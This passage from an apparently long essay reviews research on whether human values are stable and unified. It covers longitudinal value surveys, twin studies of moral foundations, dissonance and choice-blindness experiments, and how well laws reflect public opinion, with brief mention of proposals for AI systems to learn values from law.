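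About 84% of participants pressed the button. In a separate group of 83 people who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would, so people were about twice as likely to refuse in imagination as in reality. That difference alone wouldn't disprove a stable value, since facing the real situation might have shifted everyone's choices in the same way. A more serious problem for the idea of a stable value is that participants' answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

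However, a single yes-or-no choice is a crude measure. When 84% of people choose the same way, even an error-free score for the value that determines the choice would correlate with it at only about 0.66. Temporary influences would lower this further. With 192 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.10, but probably not one of 0.37, the highest possible correlation in the honesty example.

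The two measures also differed in content, since the earlier dilemmas mostly concerned human lives and the button concerned mice. Someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but be willing to give an animal a brief shock. To separate this explanation from a real gap between words and acts, researchers could ask the same people about the mice weeks beforehand, then give each of them several real choices instead of one.

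## Stability over years and studies of twins

Psychologists have given Schwartz's questionnaires to the same people again after intervals of three months to several years. If people made up their answers entirely from passing cues, those answers should change between tests. Psychologists have also compared twins to find out where the lasting differences between people come from.

### Keeping one's place

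Suppose Ruth and her colleagues rate the importance of tradition today and again in ten years. If everyone's rating rises by one point, the average rises too, which psychologists call mean-level change. But the colleagues who cared most about tradition still care the most. This is rank-order stability. Researchers usually measure it by correlating the two sets of ratings, and here the correlation is 1. If instead half the office comes to care more about tradition and the other half less, the average may stay the same while the correlation falls sharply.

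*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, cites a review by Schwartz which reports that value ratings correlate at about 0.90 when taken a month apart and about 0.60 when taken two years apart. Few people's values change much in a month, so 0.90 is roughly how closely ratings agree when values haven't changed. Dividing 0.60 by 0.90 gives a corrected two-year correlation of 0.67, so some people's values do shift relative to other people's within two years.

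Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, followed students through secondary school. The table compares both sets of results with Bardi and colleagues' results from four samples.

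| Sample | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues, 1,059 pupils and students in three samples | 3 to 12 months | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| Bardi and colleagues, 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues, 465 pupils aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues, 270 people in their twenties | 4 years | 0.69 on average, then 0.77 |

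A correlation of 0.69 means that if one of two people values tradition more at the start, there is about a 74% chance that she still does four years later. Values seem to settle between adolescence and the late twenties. The Australian adults don't fit this pattern, perhaps because they used a different questionnaire, on which they picked the most and least important values from short lists. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) found that value priorities were highly stable over three years in a much larger sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was women's conservation values (security, tradition and conformity), whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

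Average scores changed even where people mostly kept their rank relative to one another. Over their twenties, people came to care more about conservation, power and the welfare of others, and less about achievement. Differences between age groups are harder to interpret, because they may reflect either aging or the era in which people grew up. Zakharin and Bates, in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found that the oldest British and American adults scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality combined.

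Vecchione and Schwartz's team also compared each person's ranking of the ten values with their ranking four years later. For three-quarters of people, the two rankings correlated above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. This comparison gives more direct evidence about individuals' priorities, but most people rank caring near the top and dominance near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would agree to some extent. A fair test would measure how much better a person's old ranking matches their own new ranking than it matches a stranger's new ranking.

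These results are evidence against the idea that people make up their value ratings entirely on the spot. People who scored higher than others still did so four years later. Something lasting in them or their circumstances must explain this, because the questionnaire gives everyone the same cues and hardly anyone remembers their answers for that long.

Stable answers over the years need not reflect a value that operates everywhere. If Ruth answers questions about honesty by averaging how she behaves at home and at work, her answers will stay the same as long as neither habit changes. In a sample of such people, answers could correlate perfectly over time even if honesty at home didn't correlate with honesty at work. Changes in a group's average score can't show whether the value is general either, since a generation could become more honest only at work. Researchers would have to ask about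 home and work separately on both occasions, then check whether honesty at home predicts later honesty at work as well as it predicts later honesty at home.

### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations looked much less stable in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again about two years later. Individuals' scores varied substantially over time, and these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. The study also found little evidence that the foundations were heritable. The instability and the weak evidence of heritability both fit poorly with moral foundations theory's claim that people are born prepared for these concerns.

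Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, reviewed an earlier version of the paper and published his review as *Are moral foundations heritable?*. His main complaint was that the first wave measured each foundation with only two questions. In a separate sample of 28,596 people, he found that these two-question scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the four-question scales used in the second wave. With those reliabilities, scores for even a foundation that never changed would correlate between the two waves at only about 0.61, the square root of 0.53 × 0.71.

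Haidt compared the study to judging whether a mountain had moved by looking at two drawings by his eight-year-old son. Smith and colleagues had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the longer ones, but the longer scales included the same two questions. When Haidt generated four columns of random digits, the average of the first two still correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

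The objection is convincing, although it doesn't show that the foundations are stable. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, argue that political beliefs predict moral foundations, and that ideology has the emotional and genetic roots that Haidt ascribes to the foundations. If so, Ruth's steady answers about loyalty and authority might come from her politics. But the objection also bears on this explanation, because the twin study measured ideology with 23 questions, and ideology could have looked more stable only because the researchers measured it better.

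### What twins can show

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. The standard method therefore divides the differences between people into three parts: A for genes, C for the shared home and anything else that makes twins alike, and E for everything that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins are then

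identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on tradition and fraternal twins at 0.25. Subtracting the fraternal equation from the identical one gives A/2 = 0.20, so A is 0.40, C is 0.05 and E is 0.55. A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population. It doesn't mean that 40% of Ruth's concern for tradition is genetic, or that any gene encodes the idea of tradition, as Turner pointed out in defending shard theory.

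The method assumes that the parts of upbringing that affect values are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If identical twins spend more time together and talk each other into the same opinions, the method wrongly attributes the resulting similarity to genes. It also assumes that genetic effects add up and don't depend on the environment. For example, an agreeable child may receive more approval, and if that approval strengthens her kindness, the method counts the effect of the approval as genetic.

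Another assumption is that parents choose each other without regard to the trait. When traditional people marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. Suppose they share 60%, and genes account for 50% of the variation and the home for none. Identical twins will correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, and the equations will wrongly yield estimates of 40% for genes and 10% for the home.

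Timothy Bates studied Australian twins' attitudes to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, heritability was 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for the benefit of others. The shared home had little effect. Twin studies often find this, but in one analysis of moral foundations, the shared environment accounted for 33% of the variation in purity and genes for only 22%. Even when the shared environment has little effect, parents may influence each child differently, since the method counts such effects as non-shared environment.

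In a later study, *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) gave twins moral dilemmas instead of the foundations questionnaire and found consistent genetic influence on their answers. They also reanalysed the older data in ways chosen to inflate heritability, such as dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical ones. Even so, the estimates reached only 12–14% for the ten-question version of the questionnaire and 23–24% for the twenty-question version, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well. The higher figure for the longer version is what we would expect if Haidt's complaint about reliability is right. Even if answers to dilemmas are heritable, they may not predict conduct well, as the experiment with the mice showed.

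Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates thought the questionnaire's structure was also at fault. In *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), they tested it on 11,496 people in five studies and found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately. Their own model has seven foundations and separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. If a scale combines two concerns with different causes, a twin study of the total score may produce wrong estimates for both. In 2023 they reported that identical twins are more alike in their moral foundations than fraternal twins, contrary to Smith and colleagues' original conclusion. Some genetic influence therefore seems likely, but estimates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they group the answers.

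Twin studies can also test whether two values have a common source. If the same genes influence both, one twin's score on the first value should predict the other twin's score on the second better for identical twins than for fraternal ones. In *Common Heritable Effects Underpin Concerns Over Norm Maintenance and In-Group Favoritism*, Lewis and Bates studied two samples of 812 and 707 pairs of American twins and found that concern for maintaining norms and favoritism toward one's own group share genetic influences. In Bates's study of utilitarian attitudes, by contrast, the genetic influences on impartial helping and on willingness to harm were largely separate, which fits the several-latents view better than the unified view.

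None of these estimates measures how a person's values differ between contexts. Genes might make one person honest at work and another honest at home, and both habits would be heritable. Comparing one twin's honesty at work with the other's honesty at home would show whether the same genes affect both.

### Values that move together

When a person's values do change, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to move in the same direction and opposing values in opposite directions. Bardi and colleagues found this in four samples by calculating how much each value had risen or fallen for each person. Someone who came to care more about obedience, for example, usually came to care a little less about independence. Both of Vecchione's teams found a similar pattern.

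The pattern was loose. Two dimensions accounted for 33% to 36% of the variation in the changes, but they would account for at least 20% even if the changes in all ten values were unrelated. Among British students over three months, hedonism and stimulation tended to move in opposite directions, although they are neighbours on the circle. In three of the samples, Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, which means that some values must fall when others rise, but that can't explain why the values that fell were usually the opposing ones. A more serious problem is that each study measured values only twice. If Ruth felt anxious the second time, she might have rated security and tradition higher without any lasting change in her values.

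The Australian adults also reported major events over the two years, on a scale that gives 100 points for the death of a spouse and 20 for a change of school. The values of people with higher totals changed more (a correlation of 0.25), and age was less strongly related to change. Among the half with fewer events, ratings two years apart correlated at 0.36 to 0.68, somewhat higher than in the whole sample. So part of the stability in these studies may come from people's lives staying the same. The total didn't predict which way values would change, perhaps because a divorce and a promotion call for different adjustments.

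Experiments can show more directly whether changing one value affects others. For *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values. Some students then saw a made-up ranking, supposedly the average for their university, that put one group of four values at the top. They compared it with their own and explained in writing why students cared about those values. Finally, everyone ranked 16 other values. The table shows how many places each group of values moved on average.

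| Values promoted | Values of the same kind | Opposing values | Unrelated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 and +0.38 |
| Personal success and power | +2.33 | −2.49 | +0.12 and −0.31 |
| Openness to change | +2.40 | −1.76 | −0.30 and −0.49 |
| Conservation | +2.74 | −2.17 | +0.21 and −0.59 |

When four values in the ranking each rise by 2.34 places, the other twelve must fall by about 0.78 places on average, but nearly all of the loss fell on the opposing values. The students weren't simply copying the made-up ranking, because it put opposing and unrelated values about equally low and didn't include the values they ranked afterwards. The result supports Schwartz's claim that these values conflict within a person, which correlations between people can't establish.

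In another experiment, Maio and colleagues primed people with a value, which means they brought it to mind without drawing attention to it. People primed with achievement did better at a puzzle but helped the experimenter less, and people primed with benevolence did the reverse. Some famous priming results have failed to replicate, but *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies, found an average effect on behaviour of 0.37 standard deviations.

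The ranking experiment also gives some support to the construction view, since a false report about other students moved values by about two places within a single session. Maio and colleagues did not measure the values after that session, however, so the shift may have soon faded. Research that Bardi and colleagues cite found that people gave more importance to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that its importance later returned to its earlier level. People's priorities may be fairly steady, with events and suggestions shifting them only for a while, much as behaviour varied around a steady average in Fleeson's diary studies.

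## Do dissonance, moral identity and reflection unify values?

Ruth's values may have begun as separate habits, each tied to the place where she learned it, and then joined together by middle age, as shards might join into coalitions. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. She may feel uncomfortable when her conduct contradicts her opinions, and change one to fit the other. She may think of herself as an honest person and try to live up to that everywhere. Or she may notice that two of her opinions conflict and think the conflict through.

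A change unifies Ruth's values only if it lasts and carries over to situations other than the one that caused it. Making a single decision feel consistent is not enough. If the same events in a different order would have left her with quite different values, then she has still unified her values, but nobody could have discovered the result in her beforehand.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to relieve this discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance. A year earlier, Jack Brehm had published the free-choice experiment, which became a standard test of the theory. A participant rates a set of things, such as posters or holiday destinations, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. In dozens of studies, participants rated the chosen item higher the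 second time or the rejected one lower. On Festinger's theory, the good points of the rejected item bother the participant, so she comes to like it less.

But Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that a choice also reveals what a person already liked. Suppose Ruth gives two posters the same rating, but her ratings are imprecise and hide that she likes one of them a point more. She picks that one 80% of the time. Her second ratings will, on average, show the true difference, so the chosen poster will lead by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points, up from zero. She seems to have changed her preferences to fit her choice, although they stayed the same.

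Chen and Risen offered a proof that the experiment always produces this illusion. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) identifies a mistake in the proof, but shows that its conclusion holds for items that start with equal ratings. When the first ratings differ, the error can go the other way. Suppose Ruth rates one poster two points above another but really likes it only one point more. The gap will tend to shrink to one point in the second ratings. If she chooses the higher-rated poster 80% of the time, the chosen poster loses a point of its lead in those cases and recovers a point of its deficit in the other 20%, for an average change of −0.6. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the classic experiment is flawed, but they think the old results still provide some evidence, because the flaw alone should have produced many negative results,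 unless researchers left those unpublished.

Later experiments avoid the problem, and in them choosing does seem to change preferences a little. In some, participants choose only after giving both sets of ratings, which shows how much change appears when the choice can't have caused it. In others, the experimenter picks an option at random and deceives the participant into thinking she chose it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.32 to 0.49 and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. If two groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

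Choosing something may change people's preferences only when the choice is difficult. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, had people choose between lotteries for real money. For half the participants, eight target lotteries each appeared beside a plainly worse one, so they chose the targets. The other half saw the same targets beside plainly better lotteries and rejected them. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was better in some ways and worse in others. Among the 586 people who had never picked a plainly worse lottery, the earlier choices had no visible effect, as those who had chosen the targets now took them 6.05 times out of eight on average and those who had rejected them took them 6.02 times. This result is consistent with dissonance theory, since nobody regrets turning down a worse lottery, but it is evidence against the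 idea that people automatically grow fond of whatever they pick.

### How long a decision reshapes preferences

Ruth could like a poster more without changing her values. A change in how much she cares about money or free time would matter more, because it would affect other decisions too. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) looked for such changes by asking students to imagine choosing a first job.

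The students rated job features such as a private office, a cubicle, and a short or long commute before receiving two offers. One paid $800 above the industry average of $40,000 and gave more holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $600 below average and gave little holiday, but came with a private office and an 18-minute commute. After choosing, students rated the same features again. Those who took the better-paid job now minded the cubicle less and cared less about having a private office. Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift, because separate preferences come to support a single decision. Lee and Holyoak (2024) treat the changes in free-choice experiments as a type of coherence shift. Earlier studies suggest that most of the shift happens before people decide and isn't just an excuse made up afterwards.

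The first experiment, with 28 students, used a score from −5 to 5 for how far the ratings favoured the chosen job. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.95 at the moment of decision and had fallen to 0.10 a week later. A second experiment, with 82 students, used two pairs of jobs, which gave four groups of choosers. In three of the four, the ratings returned to about their starting level within 15 minutes.

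This is poor evidence that decisions unify values, and it only partly supports the construction view. The students did construct new ratings in order to decide, but the ratings then returned to where they had been, which means the students had fairly stable preferences to begin with. Their choices also mostly followed their initial leanings, which the shift strengthened but did not reverse. However, the jobs were imaginary, and the students had no reason to think about them again. Simon and colleagues expect a shift to last longer when a person keeps revisiting the decision, like someone who regrets buying a car every time she fills it with petrol.

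Some effects of choosing do last. In 2012 Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people's choices between holiday destinations still affected their ratings of those destinations two and a half to three years later. Their participants rated whole destinations, whereas Simon's students rated separate features. Perhaps choosing Greece over Portugal could make Ruth like Greece more for years without making her care more about beaches in general.

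### Arguing for higher fees

A second test of dissonance theory, called induced compliance, comes closer to moral conduct because people act against their own opinions. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells others to write. Many dissonance theorists expect students who feel they had a choice to move further towards the opinion in the essay, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

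Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 students, and kept 3,822 of them in the main analysis. Nearly all the laboratories used tuition fees as the topic. A third group wrote about policies unrelated to the one they opposed. Most students had given their opinion at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much it changed.

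| Essay and instruction | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Felt conflicted (1–5) | Change in support for the policy | Final support (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against own opinion, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.61 | +1.00 | 2.60 |
| Against own opinion, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral topic, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 1.89 | +0.47 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no effect on their opinions. Final support in the first two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model had a reported effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

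Students who wrote against their own opinion of the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote on a neutral topic, though they still firmly opposed it. They also felt more conflicted, so dissonance might explain the shift. But those who felt most conflicted moved least, which is hard to reconcile with discomfort causing the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments for the policy.

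Critics replied that the test may have been unfair. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones noticed that even students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own opinion, those who felt freer changed more. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answered that people with strong opinions might both feel less free and be less likely to change their minds. It also identified nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though people told to write had felt freer than the students in this test. Most of the older experiments had fewer than 25 people per group, so they could easily have exaggerated the effect.

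Ordinary life may produce more dissonance than writing a short essay does, since someone who endures months of hardship to join a group has much more to justify. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reviews research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and a group that expected the end of the world, and argues that the predicted self-justification does not appear in these cases either. Dissonance might still help bring Ruth's opinions into line with her conduct, but nobody has shown that the effect is strong, or that it makes her conduct at home consistent with her conduct at work.

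### Wanting to be an honest person

If Ruth thinks of herself as honest, she does so both at the office and in the shop, so the idea might connect habits she learned separately. Psychologists use the term moral identity for how central being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. In a common questionnaire, published by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed in 2002, respondents read a list of traits such as caring, fair and honest, and say how important it is to them to be someone who has these traits.

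*Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation was about the same for helping others, avoiding harm and behaving ethically. Hartshorne and May found a similar correlation between cheating on one test and cheating on another. So knowing how much Ruth wants to be moral helps us predict her behaviour about as well as having once seen her resist a chance to cheat.

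Unreliable measurement could partly explain why the correlations are weak, as with the honesty questionnaire. But the correlations were higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from how people like to describe themselves. They were lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or used priming. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological constructs do.

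Moral identity is also more closely related to the emotions people say they generally have than to their immediate reactions. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found that it correlated at 0.38 with general reports of emotions such as guilt and pride, but at only 0.24 with emotions measured at a particular moment.

These correlations don't test whether moral identity unifies values, because people with a strong moral identity could behave somewhat better on average and still be scrupulous in one place and careless in another. If moral identity does unify values, honesty at home should predict honesty at work better among people who care a lot about being moral than among people who don't. Tobias Krettenauer and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2016, when they asked 252 people aged 14 to 65 how they saw themselves in the family, at school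 or work, and in the wider community. The differences between settings were largest at about age 25 and smaller among older people. This fits the idea that adults gradually integrate their values, but the study compared people of different ages at one time, and it didn't measure how they behaved.

### After a good deed

A moral self-image might also make people less consistent. If Ruth has spent Saturday collecting for a charity, she may feel entitled to exaggerate a small insurance claim on Monday. *Moral Licensing*, a cross-cultural meta-analysis, describes this as a bias that lets people behave immorally without threatening their moral self-image. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from moral consistency, where one good deed leads to another, and moral compensation, where people try to make up for a bad one. Together, these three ideas could explain almost any sequence of acts,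 so they are useful only if researchers say in advance which one they expect.

The evidence for licensing is mixed. In a 2009 experiment, people who had written about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed to reproduce this in three attempts, the last with 940 participants. A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues did find licensing across many experiments, but the effect was much larger when other people had seen the first good deed. This suggests that people are managing their reputation at least as much as their self-image.

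Licensing would not disprove stable values in any case. If Ruth plans to give £100 a year to charity and has just given £80, she will probably refuse the next collector, even though she cares about the poor as much as before. The several-latents view predicts this kind of alternation, since satisfying one value for now leaves more room for another. Licensing counts mainly against the claim that, because people want to be good, one good act makes another more likely.

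### Defending an answer one never gave

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden found a way to give people a false record of their own choices. In their early experiments, a participant chose which of two photographed faces she found more attractive, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand her the other one. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

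Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg then applied the trick to moral opinions in a study published in 2012. People filled in a survey on a clipboard, where they rated their agreement with statements such as one that large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden. When they turned back to the first page, a hidden slip had changed "forbidden" to "permitted", so their mark now stood for the opposite opinion. Two statements changed in this way, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes. Many gave clear, coherent arguments for the opinion they had just rejected.

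Some of these changes last. Johansson and colleagues (2013) found that people given a face they had rejected were more likely to choose it in a second round and later rated it as more attractive. The flaw Chen and Risen identified probably doesn't explain this, because the original choice suggested that the person liked that face less. But people who miss a switch probably had weaker preferences than those who catch it, and might have changed their minds anyway. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reported the same kind of shift in political opinions, in experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them to give reasons.

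When what a person says, argues and later repeats all agree, that agreement is weaker evidence of an earlier value than it looks, since any one of them could have produced the others. Someone who first met one of these participants after the switch would see her marked answer, hear her reasons for it, and find a week later that she still leaned the same way. He would naturally infer a single opinion behind all three. In a sense she would now hold that opinion, but the researchers had supplied it and she had built her reasons to fit.

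However, the trick works on one answer at a time, and many people catch it. Ruth might fail to notice a changed answer about email monitoring, but she would surely notice if a survey recorded her as approving of stealing from her colleagues. Fischhoff's distinction between ready answers and ones people work out on the spot probably applies here too. Choice blindness shows how people could acquire coherent opinions where they had only loose ones, but it is weaker evidence about values they have acted on for years.

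### Revising inconsistent choices

People in these experiments aren't aware of any inconsistency, but when people reflect, they see the conflict and decide what to do about it. The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then pointed out where their answers broke basic rules of consistency and let them reconsider. The revised answers followed nearly all of the rules more closely.

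Perhaps the students only wanted to please the researchers, who had in effect told them they were wrong. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) instead began by asking people, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as a rule against circular preferences. The same people then chose between lotteries, and whenever a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices, which suggests that at least some of their inconsistencies were mistakes by their own standards. This weakens the case for treating every preference reversal as evidence that people have no underlying preference.

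But someone who wants to be consistent still has to decide which answer to give up. Ruth, with her three job offers, preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal leaves a different ranking: A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. If she keeps her first two answers and infers the third from them, the job she chooses depends on the order of the questions.

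| Questions asked first | Answers she keeps | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over B, B over C | A, B, C |
| B or C, then C or A | B over C, C over A | B, C, A |
| C or A, then A or B | C over A, A over B | C, A, B |

All three rankings are consistent, so she can't tell which is right from consistency alone. If she cares slightly more about pay than about hours or interesting work, she has a reason to rank A first, and with enough thought she might do so whatever order the questions came in. If she has no such leaning, reflection will still give her a stable ranking, but which one she reaches will depend on how the conversation went.

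### Whether philosophers do better

Professional philosophers have spent years making their moral opinions consistent, so they are a good group for testing whether the order of moral dilemmas affects people's judgements. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one kind of dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes one person into its path. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

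The result for principles matters most here. Philosophers are consistent if they judge two cases alike and then reject the principle that separates them, or if they judge the cases differently and then accept it. But some of them would have taken the opposite position if they had read the cases in the other order. The order then also affects their judgment of every later case to which they apply the principle.

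In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it. The results show that people can feel settled on a question and still answer it differently depending on what came just before. They don't show that the conclusions people reach after years of reflection depend on where they started, because these dilemmas are unusually finely balanced and a few minutes is a short time to think.

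### Reflecting together

Other people can supply arguments that Ruth would never think of alone. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. If people share deeper values that they have not fully worked out, discussion might bring their opinions together.

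Christian List and colleagues (2013) used several of these polls to distinguish agreeing on an answer from seeing the question in the same way. Suppose a town can spend a little, a moderate amount or a lot on its buses. People who most want to spend a lot, or a little, would normally rank the moderate amount second. If everyone's ranking follows this pattern, people can disagree about how much to spend while all seeing the choice as running along one line from less to more. After deliberating, participants' rankings came closer to such a pattern, especially on issues that the public had thought about less, but participants did not generally agree more about what to do.

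People who discuss divisive issues together sometimes move closer on policy as well. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five such issues, and the opinions of Democrats and Republicans moved substantially towards each other compared with those of a control group. However, all the participants had read the same briefing material and heard the same experts. They may have converged because the arguments drew on values they already shared, or because they had all received the same new information.

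Organisers could separate these explanations by running the same poll with several random groups, giving each the same arguments in a different order. If the groups reached similar opinions and still held them a year later, reflection would be bringing out views that the order did not create. If each group became more consistent but settled on a different answer, its members would have formed that answer together, and it would depend partly on which arguments they heard first.

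## What laws and institutions record

In Britain, an employee who pads a mileage claim commits fraud. Perhaps Parliament made this a crime because most people value honesty. If most laws come about this way, a society's statutes are further evidence of what its members value. If that evidence is redundant with what members say and do, someone could infer the same values from either source alone, and could roughly predict the laws from what members say and do.

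### Shared feelings or old bargains

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, argued in 1893 that an act is a crime because it offends feelings that nearly everyone in a society shares. He thought commercial and administrative law, which mostly makes people put things right instead of punishing them as criminal law does, had little to do with these shared feelings.

John Nay makes a broader claim in *Law Informs Code* (2022). He proposes that AI systems learn from law what humans want and how they communicate their goals when nobody can foresee every situation. He thinks only democratic governments should make law, so that it continues to reflect human opinions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also proposes designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, as a supplement to other approaches. Obeying the law is easier to justify than learning values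 from it. People often have good reason to obey a compromise that none of them likes, but an AI system can learn human values from law only if the law contains them.

On the rival account, laws reflect bargains, power and accident. A legislator from a farming district might vote for a harbour subsidy in return for a port legislator's vote for a farm subsidy, and both subsidies can pass even if most voters oppose each of them. Laws also tend to stay in place once people have built businesses and careers around them, which social scientists call path dependence. In the 1990s the economist Rafael La Porta and his colleagues argued that commercial law still differs between countries according to whether it descends from English common law or from a continental code. Many countries got their commercial law from a colonial power. Senegal's commercial law at independence came mostly from France,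 so it is weak evidence of what people in Senegal valued.

### How often policy matches the majority

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in every American state and found that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time. Matsusaka (2010) studied ten prominent issues across the 50 states and found agreement 59% of the time, nine percentage points above chance. At that 59% rate, if majorities are equally likely to favor or oppose a policy, learning that a state has the policy reduces uncertainty about the majority's view only from one bit to about 0.98 bits. In the earlier example, observing a single act reduced uncertainty about a person's honesty by a similarly small amount.

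Lax and Phillips also found that policy responds strongly to opinion, which can be true even when policy in many states differs from what the majority wants. Suppose support for a policy is 55% in ten states, 65% in another ten and 75% in ten more, and only the last ten adopt it. Twenty of the thirty states lack a policy that most of their people support, but the policy exists exactly where support is highest. Someone reading the statutes could tell where support is higher, but would wrongly conclude that most people in the other twenty states oppose the policy. Questionnaires have a similar problem when their baselines differ between countries.

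These studies rely mostly on opinion polls, and people may not have thought much about a policy before a pollster calls. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used referendums instead. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. He compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws with their districts' later votes on the same laws. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. The figure for all laws is probably higher, because people seldom collect signatures against a popular law.

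When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Close elections, term limits and media attention made no reliable difference. Much of the agreement between legislators and their districts therefore seems to arise because voters elect people who already think roughly as they do. Some of the disagreement may be honest error. Matsusaka cites research in which legislators misjudged what their constituents wanted, and sometimes changed their votes when researchers corrected them.

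A state's policies taken together correlate with how liberal or conservative its citizens are, even though any one policy is a poor guide to opinion on that issue. Similarly, an average of many acts reveals a trait that a single act doesn't. The match between policy and opinion may also be improving on prominent issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the mismatch with newer data but finds some progress on seven health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with majority opinion when the majority was large.

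### Whose preferences count

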